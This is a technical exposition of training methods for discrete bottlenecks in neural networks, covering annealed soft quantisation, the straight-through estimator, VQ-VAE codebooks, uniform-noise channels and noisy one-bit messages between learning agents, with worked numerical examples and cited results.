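Wang and colleagues restrict the weights of two Llama 3.2 language models, with one and three billion weights, to −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a common scale. Their soft quantiser is the weighted average of these levels, the same function that Agustsson and colleagues use. Training first blends a growing proportion of the soft weights into the original ones at a constant temperature. The temperature then follows half a cosine wave down to zero. Halfway through this descent, the hardness has only doubled. It has grown about 41-fold after 90% of the descent and about 4,000-fold after 99%, so nearly all the hardening happens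 in the last tenth. In a network with a decoder, such a schedule would give the decoder a lot of time to invert the soft quantiser.

*dMX* (2026), which learns how many bits to give different parts of a network, also has a long soft phase. It keeps its smooth step function almost linear for the first 60% of training, then increases the steepness exponentially from 8 to 400. Other lengths for the soft phase worked about as well.

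However, starting very soft can make the result worse. In *BCJR-QAT*, Iyengar (2026) compressed one layer of the smaller Llama model to two bits per weight, using a code that chooses the levels of neighbouring weights jointly. An existing method without further training gave a perplexity of 10.219, where lower values mean better text prediction. Annealing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.05 over ten steps gave 10.224, slightly worse, while ten steps starting from 0.3 gave 10.135.

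According to Iyengar, at high temperature each soft value is close to the average of all the levels, so the gradient carries little information about which level is best. The first steps then moved the weights in poor directions, and the remaining steps could not fully undo this. The runs differed only in their schedule, but there was just one short run of each kind, and a longer run might have recovered.

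A theoretical result supports this. Felix Arredondo and colleagues study soft clustering, in which each centre moves to a weighted average of the data. They prove that above a critical temperature, placing all the centres at the mean of the data, where they cannot distinguish between data points, is a local optimum. This happens when the hardness κ is below 1/(2λ), where λ is the largest variance of the data along any direction. Training a network on a task also affects its centres in other ways, so the threshold is only a rough guide to how soft is too soft.

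Iyengar also warns against judging a run by its soft loss. In the better run, the soft loss jumped at the eighth step while the hardened model's perplexity kept falling. He recommends hardening saved copies of the network during training and testing the hardened copies.

### Hardening some parts before others

A single schedule lowers the temperature of all layers at the same rate, although some tolerate quantisation better than others. Wang and colleagues estimate the curvature of the loss with respect to each weight matrix and keep the more sensitive matrices at a higher temperature for longer, though all the temperatures still reach zero by the end of training.

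Compared with one schedule for all matrices, this raised the average score on five language and reasoning tests from 0.540 to 0.547 for the smaller model, and from 0.599 to 0.601 for the larger one. The best earlier method in the comparison, which uses hard weights from the start, scored 0.519 and 0.576. The single schedule therefore already achieved most of the improvement over that method, though the earlier method's scores come from another paper's runs.

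Another option is to finish hardening one layer before starting the next, so that each later layer trains on input from layers that are already hard. Iyengar tried this on OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights, using four training steps per layer. The error in each layer's output fell by 17 to 20% compared with the existing method, but the whole model's perplexity rose from 9.09 to about 10.4. He attributes the rise to matching each layer's output separately, since training on the whole model's output worked for Llama. But the OLMoE run also started at a temperature of 1.0, which did harm in the Llama experiment, so it is not a clean test of hardening layer by layer. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* compares hardening single units with hardening whole layers or the whole network at once.

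### What annealing guarantees

If training ends with fully hard codes, the finished decoder cannot depend on soft values, even if it did earlier in training. Nearly hard codes do not guarantee this. Iyengar's schedule brings the soft output to within a few percent of the hard one before the final switch. That may be close enough for weights, but a decoder can still use differences of that size in a code.

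With the usual exponential weights, no finite κ closes this gap completely, so training has to end with a switch to hard assignment. Felix Arredondo and colleagues analyse Entmax-1.5, an alternative formula whose weights can be exactly zero. It assigns a value entirely to its nearest centre when the squared distance to the second-nearest centre is larger by at least 2/κ. Values closer to a boundary remain soft, and an encoder might learn to place its outputs there, so training still needs the final switch.

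Annealing does not guarantee that the encoder learns under a discrete bottleneck. Unless the designer supplies an artificial gradient, the encoder receives none after the switch to hard quantisation. It then keeps what it learned while the bottleneck was soft, and further training can improve only the decoder, as *Soft then Hard* (2021) does after a first stage with noise.

How much retraining the decoder helps depends on the encoder. In the earlier example, the network with y = 0.1x has an error of 0.583 when hard codes replace the soft ones. Retraining its decoder can lower this only to 0.333, because every input has the same code. The network with y = 0.475 + 0.05x has a larger initial error, 0.89, but retraining lowers it to 0.083, as good as a genuine one-bit code, because its values happen to fall on both sides of the rounding boundary.

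Annealing is used in the hope that an encoder of the first kind will spread its values over several levels as inversion becomes harder, while the gradient is still large enough for it to do so. The image compressor's good results suggest that its encoder learned to use many centres, but they do not show for how much of training the limit was effective.

Two later compressors dropped the annealing schedule. *Conditional Probability Models for Deep Image Compression* (2018) uses hard codes in the forward pass and soft quantisation only to compute gradients, which avoids having to choose an annealing strategy. *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) does the same, and notes that this prevents inversion as annealing does and makes it easier to train the compressor together with an image classifier.

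## Keeping the forward pass hard and approximating only the gradient

Inversion also happens in practice. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) report that they could not train a network from scratch with the annealed soft quantiser of Agustsson and colleagues because "the decoder was always able to invert the continuous relaxation during training", so no quantisation took place. They give no schedule or measurements, so it is unclear how slowly they hardened the quantiser. Agustsson and colleagues started from a trained network, which may be why their version worked.

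Van den Oord and colleagues adopted the straight-through estimator instead, so their network quantises fully from the first training step.

### One number, step by step

Suppose the encoder's output is y = 0.4, the decoder multiplies the code by 10, and the right answer is 8.

1. In the forward pass, rounding turns 0.4 into 0. The decoder outputs 0, and the squared error is 64.
2. In the backward pass, the derivative of the error with respect to the code is 2 · (0 − 8) · 10 = −160.
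3. The chain rule would now multiply −160 by the slope of rounding, which is 0. The straight-through estimator multiplies it by 1, as if the code were y itself, so y receives a gradient of −160.
4. With a step size of 0.001, y rises to 0.56. This rounds to 1, the decoder outputs 10, and the error falls to 4.

Programmers usually write the quantised value as

y + sg[round(y) − y],

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant in differentiation. In the forward pass, the two copies of y cancel and leave the rounded value. In the backward pass, only the first y counts, and its derivative is 1.

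The decoder receives only the rounded value, so it has nothing to invert, however large it is or however long it trains. The limit of m log₂ L bits therefore holds at every training step. The decoder also receives the same kind of input in training as in use, so performance does not drop from replacing soft codes with hard ones.

With the straight-through estimator, the encoder keeps learning under the hard bottleneck, unlike the encoder of an annealed network after its final switch. The earlier encoder y = 0.1x gives every input the code 0. If the factor 0.1 is a trainable parameter w and the decoder adds 0.5 to the code, the true derivative of the error with respect to w is 0, but the straight-through estimator gives −0.67. Gradient descent therefore raises w, and once w exceeds 1/3, the largest inputs receive the code 1.

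### Why the crude gradient is popular

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits in which 2,000 binary units, each on about 10% of the time, turned parts of the network on or off. The straight-through version had the lowest test error of seven variants, at 1.39%, while the others ranged from 1.60% to 1.96%. Multiplying the gradient by the slope of a smooth curve made the results worse.

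Theis and colleagues similarly found that the identity gradient worked as well as more sophisticated choices in image compression. Their compressor matched or beat JPEG 2000 in perceptual quality. When the quantiser has only two levels, some designers still prefer a smooth gradient, and *Compression Through Time* uses the derivative of tanh.

Keeping real rounding also gives the decoder its exact gradient. Theis and colleagues use JPEG to illustrate what happens when random noise replaces rounding. Rounding produces blocky artefacts but noise produces grain, so a decoder trained on the noisy version would learn to remove the wrong defect. Using the noisy version only for the encoder's gradient would avoid this, but would require running the decoder twice at every training step.

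### Learned codes

When the levels are vectors, training also has to place them. The network of van den Oord and colleagues, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), replaces the encoder's output z with the nearest vector e in its codebook, passes e to the decoder, and copies the decoder's gradient back to z. This gives the codebook no gradient from the task, so the loss has three terms:

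reconstruction error + |sg[z] − e|² + β|z − sg[e]|².

The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code vector towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the code vector. Without it, the outputs could keep growing if the code vectors learned more slowly than the encoder.

If z = (0.4, 0.3) and the nearest code vector is e = (0, 0), the squared distance between them is 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves e to (0.08, 0.06). With the paper's value of β = 0.25, the commitment loss moves z a quarter as far in the opposite direction, and the copied gradient also changes z. Values of β from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results.

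On small photographs, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value to describe a picture, compared with 4.51 for a similar network with a continuous code and 5.14 for an earlier discrete method. In another test, van den Oord and colleagues encoded each frame of a video game as three symbols of nine bits each, a total of 27 bits, which is fewer than a computer normally uses to store one real number. The rebuilt frames kept much of the room layout and nearby walls but not the exact pixels, as one would expect if the decoder really received only 27 bits.

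### Hard codes with soft gradients

The two compressors that dropped annealing use a hybrid of hard codes and soft gradients. For learned code vectors, Gregorová, Desaules and Kalousis (2021), in *Learned Transform Compression with Mized Entropy Encoding*, give the decoder

soft + sg[hard − soft].

The soft values cancel in the forward pass, so the decoder receives the nearest code vector. In the backward pass, the gradient flows through the soft average to the encoder and to all the code vectors, which makes the codebook and commitment losses unnecessary.

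The hardness now affects only the gradient. Annealing makes a network's code discrete by raising the hardness, which weakens the gradient. The hybrid's code is discrete at any hardness, so the hardness can stay low, and Gregorová and colleagues keep it at 1 throughout. Their experiments are a proof of concept on 32×32-pixel images.

The same construction works when the discrete choice is random. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) simulates systems in which one reaction happens at a time. The simulation uses the sampled reaction, while the gradient comes from a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a noisy form of soft assignment. This gradient is biased, but it was effective in all the paper's applications.

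With learned code vectors, as with whole numbers, a compressor's rate has no usable gradient either. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Vector Quantization for Rate-Distortion Optimization of Generative Image Compression*, solve this with a method called RDVQ, which relaxes only the rate estimate. If p_k is the soft weight of code vector k and q_k its predicted probability, the estimate for one symbol is

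−Σ_k p_k log q_k.

Moving the encoder's output changes the weights p_k smoothly, so the encoder can learn to choose codes that take few bits to store. The decoder always rebuilds the picture from the nearest code vectors.

Jiang and colleagues tested the relaxation by removing it. The table reports FID, which measures how much the statistics of the reconstructed images differ from those of the originals.

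| Version | Bits per pixel | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RDVQ | 0.0247 | 19.96 |
| Without the relaxed rate | 0.0464 | 86.93 |
| Rate set by shrinking the codebook | 0.0247 | 28.08 |

The soft rate can still be wrong. If an output lies almost halfway between a 10-bit code and a 2-bit code, but slightly nearer the first, the estimate is about 6 bits while the file uses 10. An encoder could exploit this error, but the file would be larger, and the decoder would still receive no more information than the hard code contains.

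### What the copied gradient gets wrong

In the one-number example, training does not settle after the first step. At y = 0.56 the code is 1, the output is 10 instead of 8, and the copied gradient is 40. The next two steps take y to 0.52 and then 0.48, which rounds to 0 again, and the gradient of −160 raises y to 0.64. The cycle then repeats, with the code at 0 in one step out of five. A smaller step size makes each change in y smaller but leaves this proportion unchanged.

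The estimator pushes y towards 0.8, which would be the best value for a network without a quantiser but is not a permitted level. The decoder could end the cycle by learning to multiply by 8, but a real decoder has to use the same levels for many different pictures.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains the estimator's error as that of a first-order approximation. The estimator replaces the true difference in loss between two codes with the slope multiplied by the distance between them. In the example, going from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 60, but the slope at 1 gives a fall of 40. Bengio and colleagues call the estimator clearly biased and write that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, though not necessarily through several. In the example, the estimator has the wrong sign at code 1 even with one unit, so their statement seems to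 hold only if the loss is nearly linear between the levels.

Two papers from 2026 relate the size of the error to the distance between the encoder's output and its code. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, bound the difference between the copied gradient and the gradient without a quantiser by

(curvature of the loss) × (distance from output to code).

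At y = 0.4 the gradient without a quantiser would be −80, so the copied gradient of −160 is off by 80. This error is the curvature, 200, multiplied by the distance between y and its quantised value, 0.4. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) derive the squared form of this relation in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, where halving the distance cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

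Both results are comparisons with the unquantised network. A small difference means the encoder trains almost as it would without a bottleneck. This is a good guide when the levels are close together, but less so when there are only two levels.

### Codes that go unused

A hard quantiser cannot pass more information than its codebook allows, but it often passes too little because many code vectors go unused. In a VQ-VAE, training updates only the code vectors that are closest to some encoder output. Łańcucki and colleagues point out that if the code vectors are longer than the encoder's outputs, nearly all outputs are closest to the shortest code vector, and the others are never updated.

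Their remedies were to normalise the encoder's outputs, train the codebook ten times faster than the rest of the network, and periodically rebuild it by clustering recent outputs. In their speech recogniser, normalisation alone raised the phoneme error rate from 16.9% to 17.6%. Training the codebook faster as well lowered it to 13.1%, and all three together gave the 9.8% mentioned earlier. Codebook use rose from the equivalent of 16 equally common vectors to 574, or from 4 to 9.2 bits per symbol.

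Larger codebooks do not help by themselves. Fang, Guo and colleagues trained VQ-VAEs on photographs of faces and measured how evenly the networks used their codes. Converted to bits per symbol, the results are:

| Codebook size | Limit | Standard training | With matched distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 16.5 |

The last column shows results with an added penalty that moves the codebook's mean and covariance towards those of the encoder's outputs. For the larger codebook, the penalty also lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.0118 to 0.0083.

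Unused code vectors and inaccurate gradients can reinforce each other. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, describe a loop in which the encoder's outputs move during training but the unselected code vectors do not, so the distance between them grows. This makes the copied gradient less accurate, which moves the outputs further. In their comparison, a standard network used only 1.4% of its 65,536 code vectors, which limits it to about 10 bits per symbol instead of 16.

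Their remedy also moves unselected code vectors towards nearby outputs and replaces dead ones. It then freezes the encoder once the commitment loss has not fallen for ten passes through the data. FID improved to 2.10, from 2.39 with the best earlier methods. Those methods already used every code vector, so full use does not guarantee a good codebook. Fang, Mou and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the codebook with the smallest error uses all its vectors, but a codebook that uses all its vectors can have a larger error than necessary. For example, if one of two codes represents only 1% of the data, both count as used, but that code adds little.

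### Letting the task train the codebook

Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2025), in *DiVeQ*, replace the copied gradient with one that also reaches the codebook, so they need no extra losses. With c as the nearest code vector and v as a little random noise, the quantised value is

z + |c − z| · sg[(c − z + v) / |c − z + v|].

The expression starts at z and moves a distance of |c − z| almost exactly towards c. Differentiation treats the direction as fixed and the distance as variable. As a result, without noise, the part of the task's gradient along the line from z to c moves the code vector, and the part at right angles to that line moves the encoder's output.

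A single number has no perpendicular direction, so the encoder would receive no gradient. In the example with y = 0.4, DiVeQ would move the level and leave y unchanged. It therefore works only on vectors and cannot replace the straight-through estimator in a compressor that rounds each coefficient separately.

*Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIT-VQ, which lets the designer choose how much of the gradient along the line the encoder keeps. The method also ties the code vectors together through shared parameters, so updating one moves the others.

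DiVeQ's main advantage in the tests was reliability. Vali and colleagues trained speech compressors with codebooks of 10 to 13 bits and measured the intelligibility of the speech on a scale from 0 to 1. The straight-through estimator scored between 0.71 and 0.75 at three sizes but 0.40 at 11 bits, where the speech was unintelligible. DiVeQ scored between 0.82 and 0.85 at all four sizes. A variant of the VQ-VAE that updates its codebook by moving averages did about as well as DiVeQ at three sizes but failed at 10 bits.

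For generated faces, the better method depended on the settings. With a small learning rate, DiVeQ had a better FID than the straight-through estimator for an 8-bit codebook (5.90 against 6.64) but a worse one for a 12-bit codebook (7.69 against 6.69). With a larger learning rate and batch size, the straight-through estimator failed at 8 bits, with an FID of 334, while DiVeQ reached 8.44.

### What the decoder receives

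Papers describe most of these methods as hard in the forward pass, but the decoder's input differs in ways that matter for inversion.

| Method | Decoder's input in training | Decoder's input in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, copied gradient (Theis and colleagues) | rounded number | rounded number |
| VQ-VAE (van den Oord and colleagues) | nearest code vector | nearest code vector |
| Hard code, soft gradient (Gregorová and colleagues) | nearest code vector | nearest code vector |
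| RDVQ (Jiang and colleagues) | nearest code vector | nearest code vector |
| GRIT-VQ, default (You and colleagues) | nearest code vector | nearest code vector |
| DiVeQ (Vali and colleagues) | point close to the nearest code vector | nearest code vector |
| SF-DiVeQ (Vali and colleagues) | random point between two code vectors | nearest point on the lines between code vectors |

DiVeQ's noise leaks a little information about z to the decoder during training. The decoder's input is always exactly as far from z as the code vector is, so a decoder that has learned the codebook gets one equation that z must satisfy. In two dimensions, this nearly reveals the line on which z lies, but not where on that line. With dozens of dimensions, one equation narrows down z very little. Vali and colleagues found that the results hardly changed with the amount of noise as long as its variance was at most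 0.01, and they tested with exact code vectors, so their decoders evidently did not depend on the leaked information.

SF-DiVeQ, a variant in the same paper, has no discrete bottleneck at inference. It maps z to the nearest point on a chain of lines connecting the code vectors, so its output is specified by an index for the line and a real number for the position along it. Its results were often the best in the paper, but the stated codebook sizes do not include the bits needed to store that position.

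GRIT-VQ also allows the decoder to be trained on the surrogate that supplies the gradient. In the paper's main formula, this surrogate has the same value as the hard code. The theoretical analysis instead uses a version that moves from z towards the code by a distance the designer chooses. If z moved halfway to a code at 0, then 0.4 would become 0.2 and 0.2 would become 0.1, so a decoder could recover z by doubling the surrogate.

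Even the standard formula z + sg[c − z] can differ slightly from c, because the two copies of z may not cancel exactly in floating-point arithmetic. The error is around the eighth decimal place in the 32-bit format, but can reach the third in bfloat16. Rounding to whole numbers does not have this problem. For learned vectors, a programmer can avoid it by passing c itself to the decoder and defining the backward pass separately.

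Some recipes also begin training without a quantiser. Łańcucki and colleagues let the encoder's outputs stabilise this way before building the first codebook. Their decoder receives continuous values until hard quantisation starts, so losses from this first phase don't measure how well the network works with a discrete code.

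## Adding noise so that fine differences cannot be read

The straight-through estimator prevents inversion by keeping the forward pass hard, but the encoder then learns from a made-up gradient. Adding noise avoids both inversion and the made-up gradient, but the network being trained then differs slightly from the one in use. If training adds a random number to each coefficient, two coefficients that are close together produce overlapping ranges of values, and the decoder cannot distinguish them. Magnifying the difference does not help, because it magnifies the noise as well. The noisy value still rises one for one with the coefficient, so the encoder receives the exact gradient of the noisy network's loss.

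### How many bits get through

The usual noise u is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, which is as wide as the range of values that round to one whole number. Agustsson and Theis treat the step from y to y + u as a channel, the uniform noise channel, and ask how much information passes through it. This amount is the entropy of y + u minus the entropy of u. The entropy of a continuous quantity is the average of −log₂ of its density. The density of u is 1 everywhere in its range, so its entropy is 0 and the information equals the entropy of y + u.

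In the earlier example, x is uniform from −0.5 to 1.5, so y = 0.1x is uniform over a range of width 0.2. The sum of two independent uniform numbers, with widths a and b and a ≤ b, has a density in the shape of a trapezoid. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/b over a distance a, stays flat over a distance b − a, and falls back to 0 over a distance a. The flat part contributes (1 − a/b) log₂ b to the entropy, and the two slopes together contribute (a/b) log₂ b + a/(2b ln 2). The total is

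log₂ b + a/(2b ln 2).

For y = 0.1x, a is 0.2 and b is 1, which gives 0.1/0.693, or about 0.14 bits. For y = x, y has the wider range, so a is 1 and b is 2, which gives 1 + 0.25/0.693, or about 1.36 bits.

With soft rounding and no noise, a decoder can recover x exactly from the output of the encoder y = 0.1x. With noise, the best possible decoder has an error of 0.300, only slightly below the 0.333 of a decoder that always outputs 0.5. When hard codes replace the noisy ones, the decoder that was best under noise always receives 0 and outputs 0.5, so its error rises only to 0.333. The same switch to hard codes raises the error of the decoder that inverts soft rounding from 0 to 0.583.

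Under noise, the encoder y = x does much better than the alternative, so training now favours it, and it also works with hard codes. Its error is 0.0625 with noise and 0.083 with hard codes. The error is slightly lower with noise because the noisy code carries 1.36 bits and the hard code only 1. For example, the decoder can infer from a received value of −0.8 that x is below −0.3, which it could not infer from the hard code 0.

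The same reasoning gives a general limit. If all the encoder's outputs lie within a range of width w, then y + u lies within a range of width w + 1. The uniform distribution has the most entropy of any distribution on an interval, so at most log₂(1 + w) bits reach the decoder, however large it is. For outputs between 0 and n − 1, w is n − 1 and the limit is log₂ n bits, the same as for a hard code with n levels.

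### Escaping the noise by scaling up

The limit depends on w, and nothing so far stops the encoder from increasing w. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by ten, the noise becomes ten times smaller relative to them. The last column of the table shows the loss R + λD for λ = 10, where R is the number of bits that reach the decoder.

| Encoder | Bits reaching the decoder | Lowest possible error | Loss at λ = 10 |
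|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.1x | 0.14 | 0.300 | 3.14 |
| y = x | 1.36 | 0.0625 | 1.99 |
| y = 10x | 4.36 | 0.0008 | 4.37 |
| y = 100x | 7.65 | 0.000008 | 7.65 |

A network that minimises only the error would increase the scale indefinitely. If the loss also penalises bits, y = x is the best of the four at λ = 10, and a larger λ would make a larger scale optimal.

In a compressor, scaling up only makes the file larger than the designer wanted. It does not create a gap between training and use, since rounding 10x also gives about 4.4 bits. Scaling up is more serious in a network that is supposed to send a single bit, because the hard code then keeps only whether the value is above or below a threshold, and the decoder loses everything else it learned to read.

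Penalising the rate did not help with noiseless soft rounding, because the usual rate formula gave 0 bits for a code from which the decoder could recover x exactly. With noise u, the formula becomes −log₂ p(y + u), where p is a learned density. The average rate equals the information that the decoder gains if p is accurate, and exceeds it otherwise. The encoder therefore cannot send more information than the average rate, as long as the noise is independent across coefficients.

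The alternative to a penalty is to bound the range of the encoder's outputs. If a fixed function squeezes each output into a range of width 1 before uniform noise of width 1 is added, each output can carry at most one bit, whatever the encoder does.

### One random number for all coefficients

Agustsson and Theis warn against adding the same noise to every coefficient. If the coefficients are 0 and 0.037 and the noise is 0.31, the decoder receives 0.31 and 0.347. If the encoder has learned to keep the first coefficient at 0, the decoder can read the noise from it and subtract that noise from every other value it receives, which here recovers 0.037 exactly.

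The problem does not show up in the rate term when the rate is computed separately for each coefficient. A coefficient that is always 0 adds nothing to the rate, because 0 + u has an entropy of 0 bits. The others add as much as they would with independent noise, although the decoder can now read them to unlimited precision. Sharing the noise is an easy mistake to make in code, for example by drawing one random number per picture that the software then copies to every coefficient, and it will lower the training loss.

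### Using the same noise after training

A compressor trained with noise usually switches to rounding when it writes files, so the decoder faces a kind of input that it did not see in training. Agustsson and Theis remove this mismatch with universal quantisation, a technique from the 1960s. The sender and the receiver generate the same random offset u, for instance from a shared seed. The sender transmits the whole number

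K = round(y − u),

and the receiver computes K + u. For y = 0.4 and u = 0.3, the sender rounds 0.1 to 0, and the receiver gets 0.3. For u = −0.2, the sender rounds 0.6 to 1, and the receiver gets 0.8. Over all offsets, the received value has exactly the same distribution as y plus uniform noise.

Sending K also takes no more bits than the information it conveys. For y = 0.1x, four out of five offsets round all inputs to the same whole number, so K carries no information. For the remaining fifth, a rounding boundary falls within the range of y and divides the inputs into two groups, so K carries 0.72 bits on average. The average over all offsets is one fifth of 0.72, or 0.14 bits, as before.

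The receiver can be given this shared offset, unlike the training noise, because it gets only a whole number and never y + u itself. The offsets for different coefficients must still be independent to match the training noise.

The method works only for special kinds of noise. Agustsson and Theis prove that no efficient algorithm can transmit samples from arbitrary distributions in this way, under the standard complexity-theory assumption that RP ≠ NP. For uniform noise, the computation grows only linearly with the number of coefficients.

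### Soft rounding with noise

Agustsson and Theis used crops from a million photographs to train two compressors with noise in place of rounding. One applies a single linear formula to each block of 8×8 pixels, much as JPEG does, and the other is a deep network. On the 24 Kodak pictures, both performed better when hard rounding replaced the noise after training than when universal quantisation kept it, even though hard rounding creates a mismatch with training.

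The one-number example suggests why. For y = x, the decoder reaches a lower error with noise than with hard codes, but the noisy code uses 0.36 more bits. At λ = 10, the hard code has the lower loss, 1.83 against 1.99. Noise also leaves visible grain in the pictures, although it hides the linear compressor's blocky artefacts.

To get the benefit of hard codes without a mismatch, Agustsson and Theis apply soft rounding before the noise and a second smooth function after it. The idea comes from what real rounding would do in both places. A whole number plus noise of less than half a unit rounds back to the same whole number, so the noise has no effect on the result. With soft rounding s_α, the decoder first applies

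r_α(z) = s_α⁻¹(z − 0.5) + 0.5

to the received value z, which approximates the average of all the coefficients that could have produced z. As the hardness α grows, the whole chain approaches hard rounding. As α approaches 0, it approaches the plain noise channel.

The decoder's ability to invert soft rounding no longer matters, because noise hides the differences it would have to magnify. At α = 5, the soft values of y = 0.1x span a range of w = 0.027, so the limit log₂(1 + w) allows less than 0.04 bits. At α = 16, it allows about 0.00002 bits. The encoder that placed its values around the midpoint between two levels, and so got around soft rounding at α = 16 without noise, can now send at most 0.73 bits. For y = x, the information falls from 1.36 bits towards 1 bit as α rises.

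α rose linearly from 1 to 16 over 2 million training steps. This removed the mismatch, and the linear compressor did better than it had when trained with plain noise and then used with hard codes. The deep compressor improved only at low bit rates. The table gives results for two pictures, with the same λ in each row. PSNR measures squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher is better.

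| Compressor and picture | Noise in training and use | Noise in training, hard codes in use | Noise with soft rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Kodak picture 3 | 0.762 bits per pixel, 32.79 dB | 0.672 bits per pixel, 34.33 dB | 0.562 bits per pixel, 33.60 dB |
| Deep, Kodak picture 2 | 0.091 bits per pixel, 29.36 dB | 0.063 bits per pixel, 28.78 dB | 0.059 bits per pixel, 29.55 dB |

In the first row, hard codes and soft rounding both give smaller files and better pictures than noise. Soft rounding gives a smaller file than hard codes but a worse picture. In the second row, soft rounding gives the smallest file and the best picture, and hard codes give a smaller file than noise but a worse picture. Agustsson and Theis account for such trade-offs by comparing the methods over whole rate-distortion curves.

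Noise alone does not cure the uneven gradient of soft rounding at large α. The deep compressor would not train stably with α above 7. Agustsson and Theis therefore replace the slope at the sampled noise value by its average over all noise values. For a function h this average is

h(y + 0.5) − h(y − 0.5),

which exists even if h is a staircase. Soft rounding rises by exactly 1 over any interval of length 1, so the average slope is always 1. This is the gradient that the straight-through estimator assumes. In a noisy network it is therefore the correct average slope of the rounding step, although the full gradient still involves an approximation when the decoder's response is not linear.

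### Agents that learn to send bits

Foerster and colleagues use a bounded range instead of a price. For every one-bit message in their games, the sender's network produces a real number m. During training, the receiver gets

logistic(m + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the logistic function is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In use, the message is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

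The noise has the largest effect in the middle of the curve, where the slope is steepest. With σ = 2 and m = 0, noise of one standard deviation in either direction moves the message between 0.12 and 0.88. With m = 10, it moves the message only between 0.9997 and 0.99999. Training agents to communicate reliably therefore favours large positive or large negative values, which also survive the change to real bits.

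Foerster and colleagues compared the values learned with and without noise in the riddle about prisoners and a light switch. Without noise, the values clustered around the centre, where a receiver can read fine differences, but with noise they split into two separate groups. Adding noise was essential for successful training.

How much noise an agent needs depends on what it could gain by sending more than the permitted bits. Foerster and colleagues measured this in the game with handwritten digits, which they shortened to reduce the number of one-bit messages from four to three, two or one. They trained agents at five noise levels from 0 to 2 and divided the reward with real bits by the reward in training.

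With σ = 0.5 and one bit allowed, this ratio was about 0.7. A single bit can divide the ten digits into only two groups, so a receiver that uses only that bit guesses right at most one time in five, and every further value it can distinguish raises the reward. The agents evidently learned to use such values and lost them when real bits replaced the noisy messages. With four bits allowed, the ratio was above 1 at the same noise level. Four bits are enough for the task, so the agents gained nothing from sending more, and removing the noise made their messages clearer. Without noise, the channel could not be regularised at all. With enough noise, the agents always used it as a one-bit channel, even when sending more would have raised the training reward. These results measure the leak directly, which few papers do, but they are averages of three runs in one small game.

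The same pattern probably applies to other networks. Bypassing a bottleneck lowers the training loss most when the bottleneck is much narrower than the task requires, so a noise level that was sufficient for a wide code may be too low for a narrow one.

The paper's two estimates of the channel's capacity differ. The first uses the range of inputs for which the logistic function lies between 0.01 and 0.99, about 10 units, and assumes that readable values must be six standard deviations apart. From this, the paper concludes that the agents can reliably send only two bits when σ = 2. But six standard deviations are then 12 units, so there is barely room for two values, or one bit. The later, more careful estimate is based on how much the distributions of messages overlap, and gives two distinguishable values, or one bit, for σ above 2. "Two bits" in the first estimate may be a slip for "two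 values".

Both estimates also assume a limited decoder. The noise is added before the logistic function, which is invertible, so the message contains all the information in m + noise. An encoder could send m = −20 and m = −40, which become roughly 0.000000002 and 0.000000000000000004. A computer can store both numbers, but a decoder would have to magnify the difference enormously to use it. The logistic function therefore limits the agents as high hardness does, by making the inverse difficult to learn. Adding the noise after the logistic function would give a strict limit.

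### Noise compared with straight-through messages

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste et al., 2023) compares this noisy unit with the straight-through estimator and other methods. It also proposes a combination of the noisy unit and the straight-through estimator, which adds Gaussian noise to m, sends a bit according to the sign of the result, and uses the gradient of the smooth noisy unit for backpropagation. From the first training step onwards, the receiver therefore sees only bits.

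In one game, each of five agents receives a number from 0 to 255 and has to say whether all the numbers are the same. In an easier version, ten agents each receive a 0 or a 1, but in half the cases a random bit of the message flips on the way. In a third game, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to. Vanneste and colleagues trained agents for this game with two learning algorithms. The table shows average rewards with hard messages, where higher is better.

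| Game | Straight-through | Noisy unit | Noise and real bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, at most 5 | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 |
| Flipped bits, at most 10 | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 |
| Landmark, first algorithm | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 |
| Landmark, second algorithm | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 |

The straight-through estimator performed best in the first game and learned much faster. It came close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the noisy methods began to improve only after 15,000. Early in training, the agents' outputs are small, so the noise determines which message arrives, and the agents have to learn to produce larger outputs before they can communicate.

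With flipped bits, the straight-through agents did no better than guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps agents find a code that withstands errors by making them try more messages. They recommend the combination as the only method that did not fail in any game. However, it scored closer to the worst method than to the best in the landmark game with the first algorithm. Each figure averages five runs, which varied widely in the landmark game.

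### Noisy choices between several options

Gaussian or uniform noise suits a code made of numbers. When the code is a choice between several options, such as the vectors of a codebook, designers often use the Gumbel-softmax, introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). Maddison, Mnih and Teh developed the same idea at the same time in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016).

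Suppose the encoder gives option k the probability π_k. One way to draw an option with these probabilities is to compute

ln π_k + g_k, with g_k = −ln(−ln U_k),

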